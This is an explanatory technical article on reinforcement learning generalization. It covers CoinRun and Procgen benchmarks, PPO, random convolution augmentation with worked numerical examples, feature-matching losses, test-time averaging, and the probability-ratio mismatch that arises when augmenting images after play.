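# Random convolutions and mixed observations as aids to generalization in reinforcement learning

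## Why do agents trained on a few levels fail on new ones?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network to choose actions, often directly from camera images or screen pixels. It can score almost perfectly on the scenes it trained on and then fail on new scenes that a person would find no harder. Two remedies need little extra computation and change only the images and targets used in training. One passes each image through a convolution (a small sliding filter) with random weights. The other, called mixreg, blends images from different training levels and also blends their training targets.

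### One level of CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure this failure. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill on contact. An episode, or attempt, ends when the character dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. At each time step the agent receives an observation, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character, and picks an action such as a step or a jump. It earns a reward only for taking the coin. An integer seed determines each level's layout, hazards and artwork, so the same seed always yields the same level.

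The policy, here a neural network with weights $\theta$, maps an observation $s$ to a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for each action $a$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$. Cobbe and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.999$, so a coin 100 steps away counts for about 0.90 of an immediate one, and a coin 500 steps away for about 0.61.

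Alongside the policy, the agent learns a value function $V(s)$, which estimates the future return from observation $s$. The estimate should be high when the way to the coin is clear and low when the character is falling towards a saw. The advantage is how much better an action turned out than the value function predicted. Suppose the estimate in front of a pit was 0.6, the agent jumped, and the outcome was worth 0.8. The jump's advantage is +0.2, so training makes jumping more likely on that image and on images the network treats as similar. Which images it treats as similar depends on the features it has learned, and nothing described so far forces those features to include the pit.

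### Proximal policy optimization

Most experiments with the two methods use proximal policy optimization (PPO), the work of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The agent first plays for a while with its current weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and stores what happened; an optimizer then makes several passes over the stored batch and changes the weights. After the first change the batch comes from a policy that is slightly out of date, so PPO multiplies each stored advantage $A_t$ by the ratio of new to old action probability, and it clips that ratio to a narrow band around one. With $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that collected the batch and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ for the policy with the changed weights, the ratio $\rho_t$ and the objective are:

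$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \text{maximize the average of } \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

If the old policy jumped with probability 0.20 and the new one would jump with probability 0.26, the ratio is 1.3. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising at a ratio of 1.2, so the optimizer gains nothing by going further. This clipping removes the incentive for a large change but does not bound the ratio, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. Even so, on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty. The second average is negative because of a very low score on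 one task. A squared-error loss trains the value function at the same time. Using the ratio also assumes that its numerator and denominator refer to the same observation, in which case it is exactly one before any update. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) noted in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that if only the new policy receives an altered image, the ratio can be arbitrarily large although no weight has changed.

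### Training levels, test levels and the gap between them

The formal setting treats a game as a probability distribution $p$ over levels. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, the paper that introduced mixreg, state it this way: draw $n$ levels $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ from $p$, train on those and no others, then test on fresh draws from $p$. The test is zero-shot, which means that the weights stay frozen and the agent gets no practice on the new levels. Writing $R(\pi, \ell)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\ell$, the generalization gap is

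$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\pi, \ell_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim p}\big[R(\pi, \ell)\big].$$

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formalize the same idea as a contextual Markov decision process, one large decision problem with a context that can change only between episodes. In CoinRun, the context is the seed. The goal is to perform well on average over levels, since doing best on every level may be impossible. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that for some families of contexts, no learner can find the best policy for every context.

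The gap between training and test scores can be misleading on its own. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the test score first and using the gap as a supplement. This is sound advice for any method that makes training harder, since such a method can shrink the gap just by lowering the training score.

Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with PPO for 256 million time steps on training sets of different sizes. They used a small three-layer network (Nature-CNN) and a deeper one (IMPALA-CNN), and repeated everything five times with new training sets. These are the percentages of levels solved:

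| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solve nearly all the levels they trained on and two thirds of new ones. Even two thirds probably overstates how well they generalize. In a later and harder version of the game, a policy trained with its observations blanked out still earned about half of the maximum reward, so the baseline score for CoinRun is well above zero. Generalization depends on the network as well as the data. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network scores 17 points higher on the test and has almost closed the gap between its training and test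 performance.

### The benchmarks, and four kinds of change

That later version of CoinRun is part of Procgen, a suite of 16 games with seeded levels that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The hard protocol allows 500 training levels and 200 million time steps, and the easy one allows 200 levels and 25 million steps. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In some games the gap looked small only because the agents also did badly in training.

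Two other benchmarks use three-dimensional scenes. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested agents in DeepMind Lab on an exploration task with unfamiliar styles of floor and background. The DeepMind Control generalization benchmark (DMControl-GB) takes tasks in which the agent moves a simulated body, such as a robot's, and changes only the images. According to *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), distractions added to these tasks typically include new colours and background pictures or videos.

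These benchmarks do not all test the same thing. A test scene can differ from the training scenes in appearance, layout, viewpoint or dynamics, and the four make different demands on a policy:

- Appearance: CoinRun gets a new background picture or a recoloured floor. Every object is where it was and the right action is the same as before.
- Layout: the pits and platforms are in other places. The rules of the game still hold, but a memorized sequence of moves is useless.
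- Viewpoint: the camera tilts or shifts. The situation is unchanged, yet almost every pixel moves.
- Dynamics: gravity is stronger and jumps are shorter. The same image may now call for a different action.

Lee and colleagues distinguish visual, structural and dynamic changes. Kirk and colleagues classify camera angle, like colour, as a change to the observation. Viewpoint is worth separating from colour when the remedy is an image filter, because recolouring an object is very different from moving it across the frame. The reward can also change, but then someone has to tell the agent its new goal. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the starting state, which includes layout, 29 vary the observation and 19 vary the dynamics. Only one environment varies only the dynamics.

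In Procgen, one seed controls both appearance and layout, so a better test score does not show which of the two the agent has learned to handle. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues criticize benchmarks that rely only on seeds and call for environments where the experimenter can also set each factor separately.

### How a background comes to stand for progress

In a training level, a particular cloud might reach the middle of the image just as the character reaches a pit. The agent could then get the coin on every attempt either by jumping when the cloud is in the middle or by jumping at the edge of the pit. Both rules earn the same reward, so the reward gives the agent no basis for choosing between them. On a new level, only the rule about the pit still works.

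Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of overfitting in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Their agents trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving horizontally through the level. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, as well as clouds and background textures, all of which change steadily as the character advances. An agent shown only the scoreboard still reached the full training score of 5,000. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the mean test score from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. Repeated runs differed by about 40.

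That is good evidence that agents use such cues, but much weaker evidence that the cues account for most of the failure. An agent that scores 5,000 in training still scores only about 1,200 on new levels with the scoreboard hidden, so much of its failure has other causes. Clouds and textures were still visible, and the layouts were also new.

Song and colleagues also built a small linear model that shows why training alone does not remove the problem. Let $s$ now be the true state of the game. The agent observes two encodings of it stacked together: $W_c s$, which is the same on all levels, and $W_\ell s$, a "background" whose encoding differs from level to level. Suppose the best action is $Ps$ for some matrix $P$. A policy can take a share $\alpha$ of its answer from the first part and the rest from the background, and because the encodings preserve the state ($W_c^\top W_c$ and $W_\ell^\top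 W_\ell$ are both the identity), it outputs

$$\alpha P W_c^\top W_c\, s + (1-\alpha) P W_\ell^\top W_\ell\, s = Ps.$$

The action is perfect for every $\alpha$. On a new level $\ell'$ the second term becomes $(1-\alpha) P W_\ell^\top W_{\ell'}\, s$, which is generally the wrong action, so only $\alpha = 1$ still works. For a one-step version of the model, they proved that gradient descent from a random start cannot remove the background term, so there must be a gap between performance on the training levels and on new ones. In their simulations of the full problem, this gap grew roughly with the square root of the size of the background. Real networks are not linear, but an image has far more pixels than a game has relevant facts, and the extra pixels allow solutions that work on the training levels but fail on new ones.

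### More variety, with and without the simulator

The CoinRun table suggests that training on more levels helps, but this requires a level generator. Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, found that generated levels stopped agents from overfitting to a fixed set, but that agents could then overfit to the kind of level the generator produced.

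Roboticists use a related technique, domain randomization, to move a policy from a simulator to a physical robot. During training they vary textures, colours, lighting or physics in the simulator. Kirk and colleagues explain that a wider range of simulated conditions is more likely to include or come close to real ones. A cue like the cloud also stops being useful once the sky looks different in every episode. Domain randomization can cover all four kinds of change, including dynamics, provided the simulator has a setting for each.

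Varying a simulator's settings requires access to the simulator and knowledge of which settings to vary. Lee and colleagues give the need for a simulator as their reason for looking for another method. Data augmentation makes new training examples out of old ones. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from varying the simulator by whether the change comes before or after rendering, the step that turns the simulator's internal state into an image. Augmentation works on the finished image and has no access to the settings behind it.

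Cobbe and colleagues had already tried a simple form of data augmentation on CoinRun in 2018, covering random rectangles of each observation with random colours, which they likened to domain randomization. It improved test scores when they trained on 500 levels. Two standard forms of regularization, a penalty on large weights and batch normalization (rescaling the signals inside the network), also helped, but combining all three methods did only slightly better than the best one alone. The rectangles hide parts of the scene and leave the rest unchanged, whereas random convolution alters the colours and textures of the whole image. Mixreg combines observations from different training levels.

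## What does a random convolution do to an image?

A convolution computes each pixel of a new image from a small neighbourhood of pixels in the old one. It uses a kernel, a small grid of numbers called weights. To get one output pixel, a program lays the kernel over the matching spot in the input, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the products. It then moves the kernel one pixel along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. A 3×3 kernel with 1/9 in every cell blurs the image by averaging nine pixels. The identity kernel, which has 1 in the centre and 0 everywhere else, leaves the image unchanged.

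A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), and each output channel draws on all three input channels. One output number is therefore a weighted sum of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 input numbers. With $I$ for the input image, $g$ for the output, $\Theta$ for the weights and $c$ for the output channel:

$$g_c(x,y)=\sum_{c'=1}^{3}\ \sum_{i=-1}^{1}\ \sum_{j=-1}^{1}\Theta_{c,c',i,j}\; I_{c'}(x+i,\,y+j)$$

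Neural networks normally learn their convolution weights, but Lee and colleagues put an extra convolutional layer in front of the policy and never train it. The layer has 3×3 kernels and three channels in and out, with padding that keeps a 64 by 64 observation the same size. They draw all 81 weights at random at the start of each training iteration. In their CoinRun experiments, an iteration covers 256 time steps in each of 32 copies of the game, so 8,192 observations pass through the same filter before a new draw changes the colours.

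The method uses the identity kernel instead of a random one with probability $\alpha = 0.1$, because training on randomized images alone can make learning harder. At $\alpha = 1$ it would be ordinary PPO. Of the values tested on CoinRun with 500 training levels, 0.1 gave the best score on unseen levels.

When Lee and colleagues moved the random layer deeper into the network, scores on unseen levels fell steadily, probably because deeper layers already encode objects, so scrambling their signals destroys more than colour and texture. Random layers on the network's residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers) helped, but no more than a random layer at the input.

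### One kernel, worked by hand

Take a grey image with a single channel, in which a dark wall (0.2) on the left meets a bright sky (0.8) on the right, and every row is the same. Apply this kernel, whose weights are typical of a random draw:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&-0.2&0.1\\-0.5&0.4&0.2\\0.1&-0.4&-0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

Well inside the wall, all nine pixels under the kernel equal 0.2. The weights add up to −0.4, so the output there is 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08 throughout. In the sky, it is 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.32 throughout. Flat regions therefore stay flat. The negative values are not a problem for a network, which accepts any number, but Lee and colleagues had to rescale the colours to display such images.

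At the edge, the kernel covers part of the wall and part of the sky. Because the image's rows are identical, only the sums of the kernel's columns matter: −0.1, −0.2 and −0.1. At the last column of wall, the kernel's right-hand column lies over the sky, so the output is 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.14. At the first column of sky, only the left-hand column lies over the wall, so the output is 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.26.

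| Image column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Output | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

The edge has blurred by a pixel on each side, but the steepest step is still between columns 3 and 4. The contrast has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.24 and reversed, so the sky is now darker than the wall.

Another draw of the weights might give column sums of 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3, which add up to zero. Wall and sky would then both become 0, and only a thin line would mark where they meet. Colour images are less prone to this, because two flat colours merge completely only if they match in all three output channels. With continuous random weights this has probability zero, though the two colours can still come out very close.

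A random convolution preserves fine texture less well than edges. If the wall is replaced with vertical stripes one pixel wide that alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, $K$ gives 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.2 over a dark stripe and 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.2 over a bright one. The output is therefore an even grey with no stripes.

In a colour image, the layer multiplies the colour of every flat region by the same 3×3 matrix, so green grass might turn the same purple throughout the image. Each entry in the matrix is the sum of the kernel weights from one input channel to one output channel.

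### How large should the weights be?

If the weights are too large, the policy receives far bigger numbers than it does from an unaltered observation; if they are too small, the image fades towards zero. Suppose each weight is independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $p_1,\dots,p_{27}$ be the inputs under the kernel. Averaged over random draws, the square of the output is

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2]=\sigma^2\sum_{n=1}^{27}p_n^2 = 27\sigma^2\times(\text{mean square of the inputs}).$$

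A weight variance of 1/27, or a standard deviation of about 0.19, keeps the output at the scale of the input. If the inputs average zero, it also preserves their variance.

Lee and colleagues use the Xavier rule, a common way to set a network's starting weights, with standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{2/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})}$. They describe $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ as the numbers of input and output channels. Both would then be 3, giving a standard deviation of 0.58 and outputs three times too large. The standard form of the rule multiplies the number of channels by the number of positions in the kernel, as the machine-learning library PyTorch does (*Source code for torch.nn.init*). Both values are then 27, and the variance is exactly 1/27.

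Public code suggests that Lee and colleagues used the standard form. The file *data_augs.py*, adapted from a project on the GitHub account that also hosts their release, builds a 3×3 layer with three input and three output channels and fills it with that PyTorch function. The file was written later, so it doesn't prove which form they used in 2019. However, they say that they chose the distribution because it maintains the variance of the input, and only the count of 27 does that. The file also differs from their description in that it draws a new kernel for every observation, although frames stacked into a single observation share one.

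The scale also affects contrast. Between two flat grey regions, the layer multiplies the contrast by the sum of the 27 weights, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of all draws reverse the contrast in a given output channel, and about 68% shrink it. The same holds for a nine-weight grey kernel with variance 1/9, so the factor of −0.4 in the worked example is ordinary.

### Why shapes mostly survive

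In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied the same kind of layer for image classification and proved a general result about it. They treat a shape as a cluster of pixels with similar local texture. A transformation preserves shape if patches that were similar in the input remain more similar in the output than patches that were different.

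Take $N$ distinct patches $\mathbf{z}_1,\dots,\mathbf{z}_N$ and write each as a list of $d$ numbers, 27 for a 3×3 colour patch. The layer turns a patch into $m$ numbers, $f(\mathbf{z})=\mathbf{U}\mathbf{z}$, where the matrix $\mathbf{U}$ holds the weights and $m=3$ for a colour output. For each pair of patches, let $r_{ij}$ be the distance between them after the layer divided by the distance before:

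$$r_{ij}=\frac{\lVert f(\mathbf{z}_i)-f(\mathbf{z}_j)\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{z}_j\rVert}$$

If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, then for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(\max r_{ij}>\delta_1\big)\le\epsilon,\qquad P\big(\min r_{ij}<\delta_2\big)\le\epsilon,$$

$$\delta_1=\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2_{q}(m)},\qquad \delta_2=\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2_{1-q}(m)},\qquad q=\frac{2\epsilon}{N(N-1)}.$$

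Here $\chi^2_q(m)$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with $m$ degrees of freedom (a sum of $m$ squared standard normal numbers) exceeds with probability $q$. In the proof, each of the $m$ output differences for one pair, divided by the input distance, is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, so $r_{ij}^2/\sigma^2$ is chi-squared. Summing a failure probability of $q$ over all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs gives $\epsilon$.

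The theorem holds for any images, but its guarantee is loose. For 1,000 patches, three output channels, $\sigma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bounds are 0.01 and 5.8, so the layer could stretch one pair's distance 580 times as much as another's without violating them. Xu and colleagues therefore measured the ratios, using 1,000 patches from each of 1,000 real images. The middle 80% lay between 0.56 and 2.87, about a fivefold spread. This is narrow enough to keep a wall distinct from the sky in most draws, but two similar shades may become hard to tell apart. More output channels would narrow the spread, but the policy takes a three-channel image as input.

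The theorem compares patches, and the kernel size determines how much of the image each patch contains, though neither the kernel size nor $d$ appears in the bounds. With a 1×1 kernel, each patch is a single pixel, so the layer only remaps colours and every outline stays sharp. With a large kernel, a patch centred on a small object also includes much of its surroundings, so the layer has no patches of the object alone to preserve. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a small kernel largely keeps the shapes of cobblestones in a photograph, while a large one distorts them as though they were texture. An agent that must avoid a small saw in a 64-pixel-wide image therefore needs a small kernel.

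### Several kernel sizes, and blending with the original

Their method, RandConv, picks a random kernel width $k$ for each draw, usually from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and gives the weights a variance of $1/(3k^2)$, which is again 1/27 for $k=3$. One variant replaces the image with its filtered copy but keeps the original in a fixed share of cases, typically half. The other blends the original with its filtered copy, $wI+(1-w)(I*\Theta)$, where $*$ is convolution and $w$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The label does not change, since both images show the same scene.

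Xu and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and tested it on four other digit collections with different styles. Its average accuracy was 53.5%. Accuracy rose to 69.2% when a tenth of the training images were replaced with versions filtered by a random 1×1 kernel, and to 70.6% when half were. Randomly changing brightness, contrast and saturation instead gave 57.0%. Most of the benefit on these digits came from scrambling colours, since larger kernels added little. In the blending variant, allowing kernel sizes up to 7 instead of only 1×1 raised the average from 69.3% to 71.2%.

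Sketches, which have no colour and little texture, are a harder test of whether a network relies on shape. Xu and colleagues used PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, training on three styles and testing on the fourth. Blending raised accuracy on sketches from 55.3% to 69.7% and barely changed accuracy on photographs. Adding a loss that penalised the network for giving different answers to differently filtered copies of an image raised accuracy on sketches to 72.0%, but lowered it on photographs from 86.6% to 81.8%.

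A larger experiment shows a similar drawback. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, scored 88.2% on photographs of 200 kinds of object and 33.1% on artistic renditions of them. With the blending variant, it scored 72.7% and 35.8%. The gap narrowed by 18 points, but about 15 of those came from worse results on ordinary photographs.

### Repeating a small kernel

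Choi, Das and colleagues (2023) found in *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* that accuracy on new digit styles drops sharply as RandConv's kernel grows. In a 7×7 kernel, a pixel three steps from the centre gets, on average, as large a weight as the centre pixel. Each output pixel therefore mixes 49 input pixels without favouring the one at its own position, so small shapes are lost and artificial patterns appear. The drop was milder on PACS, which Choi and colleagues attribute to its larger images, which are 224 pixels across compared with 32 for the digits. CoinRun's images are 64 pixels across, much closer in size to the digits.

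One remedy is to apply a 3×3 kernel several times in a row, with the number of passes chosen at random from one to ten. Three passes cover the same area as one 7×7 kernel, but pixels near the centre tend to have more influence because they can reach the output by more routes. The centre pixel has 49 routes, while a corner pixel has only one, a diagonal step at each pass.

The weights can be new at every pass or the same throughout, and this choice turned out to be decisive. Choi and colleagues trained on one style at a time and tested on the others, with these average accuracies in percent:

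| Change to the training images | Digits | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 63.2 |
| RandConv | 74.8 | 67.5 |
| Repeated small kernel, new weights each pass | 74.7 | 66.5 |
| Repeated small kernel, same weights | 78.3 | 68.4 |
| Same weights, plus random offsets and contrast | 81.4 | 68.9 |

Repeating the convolution with new weights each time did no better than RandConv. Choi and colleagues argue that applying one kernel repeatedly gradually strengthens a single change of style, while applying different kernels in series adds unrelated distortions. They tested the role of distant pixels separately by shrinking the outer weights of RandConv's large kernels. Accuracy then fell less as the kernels grew, but the repeated kernel still did much better, so favouring the centre explains at most part of its advantage.

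The method in the last row of the table also shifts the position where each weight is applied to the image by a small random amount, then changes the contrast at random. The shifts bend shapes slightly, which a plain convolution cannot do. Choi and colleagues found that the complete method beat RandConv on average for all three networks and all three sets of photographs and drawings they tried, but often by only one or two percentage points. It was slightly worse on one of the four digit collections (82.3% against 84.5%).

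### Refinements since 2025

Recent work on medical scans combines several of these ideas. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) passes each scan through four random layers with kernels of width 1 or 3. After each layer, a leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by 0.1 and leaves positive ones unchanged. This makes the result nonlinear, so the theorem of Xu and colleagues does not directly cover it. The result is then blended with the original scan and rescaled to the original's overall magnitude. *Augmentation-based Domain Generalization and Joint Training from Multiple Source Domains* (2025) does much the same for images of the heart. It blends because the raw output varies so widely, and rescales to stop gradients from exploding during training. Both steps address a limit of the Xavier scale, which preserves magnitude only on average, so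 a single draw can still produce an image that is far too faint or far too strong.

More variety can also do harm. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, found that random augmentations of images can conflict with one another and distort features the network has already learned, much as a network forgets an old task while learning a new one. They improved generalization by counteracting this forgetting. They studied random augmentation in general, but a random convolution layer changes every colour at each draw, so it may well have the same problem.

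Reinforcement learning researchers still use the simple version. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) passes observations through one random convolutional layer and describes the effect only as a change of colour.

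## How is an agent trained and run on randomized inputs?

Lee and colleagues keep the random layer between the game and the policy throughout training, so the agent both plays on and learns from filtered images. In two later methods, RAD and DrAC, the agent plays on ordinary images and the training program perturbs them afterwards. With PPO, perturbing the images after play can make the training objective wrong.

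### One training iteration

Write $\phi$ for the 81 weights of the random layer and $f(s;\phi)$ for the filtered observation. With the CoinRun settings, one iteration goes like this:

1. Draw $\phi$ at random, with a 10% chance of the identity kernel.
2. Collect 8,192 time steps of play. The policy receives $f(s;\phi)$ and picks an action. The game responds only to the action, so its rules and rewards stay the same.
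3. Estimate the advantage of every action taken.
4. Update the policy's weights $\theta$ on the stored batch, still using the same $\phi$. The optimizer passes over the batch three times in minibatches of 1,024 observations, which makes 24 updates.

A run of 100 million time steps contains about 12,200 draws of $\phi$, of which about 1,220 leave the images unaltered.

For the third step, Lee and colleagues use generalized advantage estimation, which adds up changes in the value function over time:

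$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{k\ge 0} (0.95\,\gamma)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

Suppose the value estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.70 as the character jumps over a pit, with no reward yet. Then $\delta_t$ is about 0.10, and the jump gets credit for it. That credit is correct only if the jump caused the rise. If the filter changed between the two images, and the value function gave higher estimates for green skies than for purple ones, $\delta_t$ could be 0.10 even if the character had made no progress. Keeping one filter for the whole iteration avoids this source of noise.

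The random layer presumably also changes the colours that CoinRun uses to show velocity. These agents have no memory and cannot judge speed from a single frame, so the game paints two boxes in the upper-left corner of the image whose colours give the horizontal and vertical velocity. If the layer recolours them, a given speed has a different colour each time the layer's weights are redrawn, and the network has to infer the speed by comparing the boxes with each other or with the rest of the scene.

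### The policy loss and the feature-matching loss

The first part of the training loss is an ordinary policy-gradient loss computed on filtered images, where $R_t$ is the return that followed action $a_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(a_t \mid f(s_t;\phi);\theta)\; R_t\big]$$

Minimizing the loss makes actions with high returns more likely when the network receives the filtered image. Lee and colleagues write the loss in this basic form, but their experiments use PPO, which has a clipped objective and uses advantages.

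A network can lower this loss without treating the clean and filtered versions of a scene alike inside. It only has to end up with good actions for both. The second part, the feature-matching loss, compares the two versions directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h(f(s_t;\phi);\theta) - h(s_t;\theta)\rVert^2\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}, \quad \beta = 0.002$$

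Here $h$ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, the list of features from which the last layer computes the action probabilities. If the network computes different features for a pit under a blue sky than for the same pit under a purple one, minimizing the loss makes the features more similar. In iterations that use the identity kernel, the two images are the same, so the loss is zero.

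The matching loss is a sum over all the features, so it can be significant even with a small weight $\beta$. If a layer has 256 features and each differs by 0.5 between the two images, the squared distance is 64, and a weight of 0.002 gives a weighted loss of 0.128. With a weight of 1, the matching loss would probably outweigh the policy loss. The network could then match its features perfectly by producing the same list for every image, which would make it useless for playing.

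Most of the benefit seems to come from the random layer. Lee and colleagues trained agents on a single CoinRun level and tested them with new backgrounds. The success rate was 76.7% with the random layer alone and 78.1% with the matching loss added, a difference no larger than the variation between their three runs. The matching loss also requires the network to process both the clean and filtered images at each update.

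### Averaging over random layers at test time

The trained agent still expects filtered images, so its behaviour depends on which filter it happens to draw. Lee and colleagues therefore define the policy as an average over all filters and estimate this average at test time by drawing $M$ filters for each observation:

$$\pi(a \mid s;\theta) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi\big(a \mid f(s;\phi^{(m)});\theta\big)$$

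When the character stands at the edge of a pit, five filters might lead to jump probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. Perhaps the third filter gave the pit almost the same colour as the ground. An agent that used only this filter would probably fall in, but averaging over all five gives a jump probability of 0.70.

If the probability varies between filters with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $M$ independent draws has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. Going from one filter to ten cuts the standard deviation by 68% of $\sigma$, and adding another ten cuts it by only a further 9% of $\sigma$. This fits the CoinRun results of Lee and colleagues. Over 50 evaluations, the success rate rose and its variance fell as they added filters, with little further improvement beyond about ten. They used $M = 10$ from then on.

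The rise in the average success rate is harder to explain. Sampling an action from the averaged probabilities is equivalent to picking one of the $M$ filters at random and sampling from the policy's output for that filter. If the agent draws new filters at every step, the probability of each action is therefore the same whether $M$ is 1 or 100, and so is the expected score. Averaging can raise the score if the agent always takes the most probable action, because the other filters can outweigh a bad one. It can also help if the agent keeps its filters for many steps, because a single bad filter could otherwise ruin an episode.

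Each decision takes $M$ passes through the policy network, so with $M = 10$, a CoinRun episode of 1,000 steps takes 10,000 passes instead of 1,000. The random layer adds only about 330,000 multiplications per image. A graphics processor can handle the ten filtered images as one batch, which reduces the delay but not the amount of computation. Even with ten draws, the chance that none is the identity kernel is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so the agent often acts without receiving the original image.

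### Perturbing images after the agent has played

In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) proposed RAD, which alters images only during the update. The agent plays on clean images and stores its experience. The training program then takes a minibatch of this experience, alters the images and passes them to an unmodified learning algorithm. Random convolution is one of ten alterations they tried, along with cropping, rotation and colour changes. With PPO, the alteration varies across the batch but stays constant over time.

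If the program applies random filters only to stored images, a bad filter cannot spoil the agent's play while it gathers experience, and the program can reuse one image with many filters. This method also works with algorithms that learn from a replay buffer, a large store of old experience. It causes a difficulty in PPO, which uses the ratio of new to old action probabilities.

In RAD, the old probability of an action can be computed from the clean image and the new one from the altered image. Raileanu and colleagues object to this mismatch. Lee and colleagues' method avoids it by keeping the filter fixed between play and the update that follows.

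For example, an agent at a pit has three possible actions. It has seen few altered images, so a purple sky changes its action probabilities a lot. Its weights have not changed since it played. The advantages average zero under the probabilities for the clean image, as they should.

| Action | Probability, clean image | Probability, altered image | Ratio | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.2 |
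| Walk | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | −0.2 |

All three ratios should be 1. Without clipping, the objective averages each ratio times its advantage over the actions that the agent took:

$$0.5(0.40)(0.2) + 0.4(0.75)(-0.2) + 0.1(5.00)(-0.2) = -0.12$$

With the correct ratios, the result would be 0. The −0.12 measures how the agent would act on the altered image, but PPO treats it as a change in the policy since the batch was collected.

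Clipping adds a second error. PPO stops lowering the probability of a bad action once its ratio falls below 0.8, because earlier updates are assumed to have lowered it enough already. Walking is a bad action with a ratio of 0.75 before any update has taken place, so its sample produces no learning. Waiting is also a bad action, but its ratio is far above 0.8, so the clip has no effect and each sample changes the policy with five times the normal weight. The update for jumping has only 0.4 of its normal weight.

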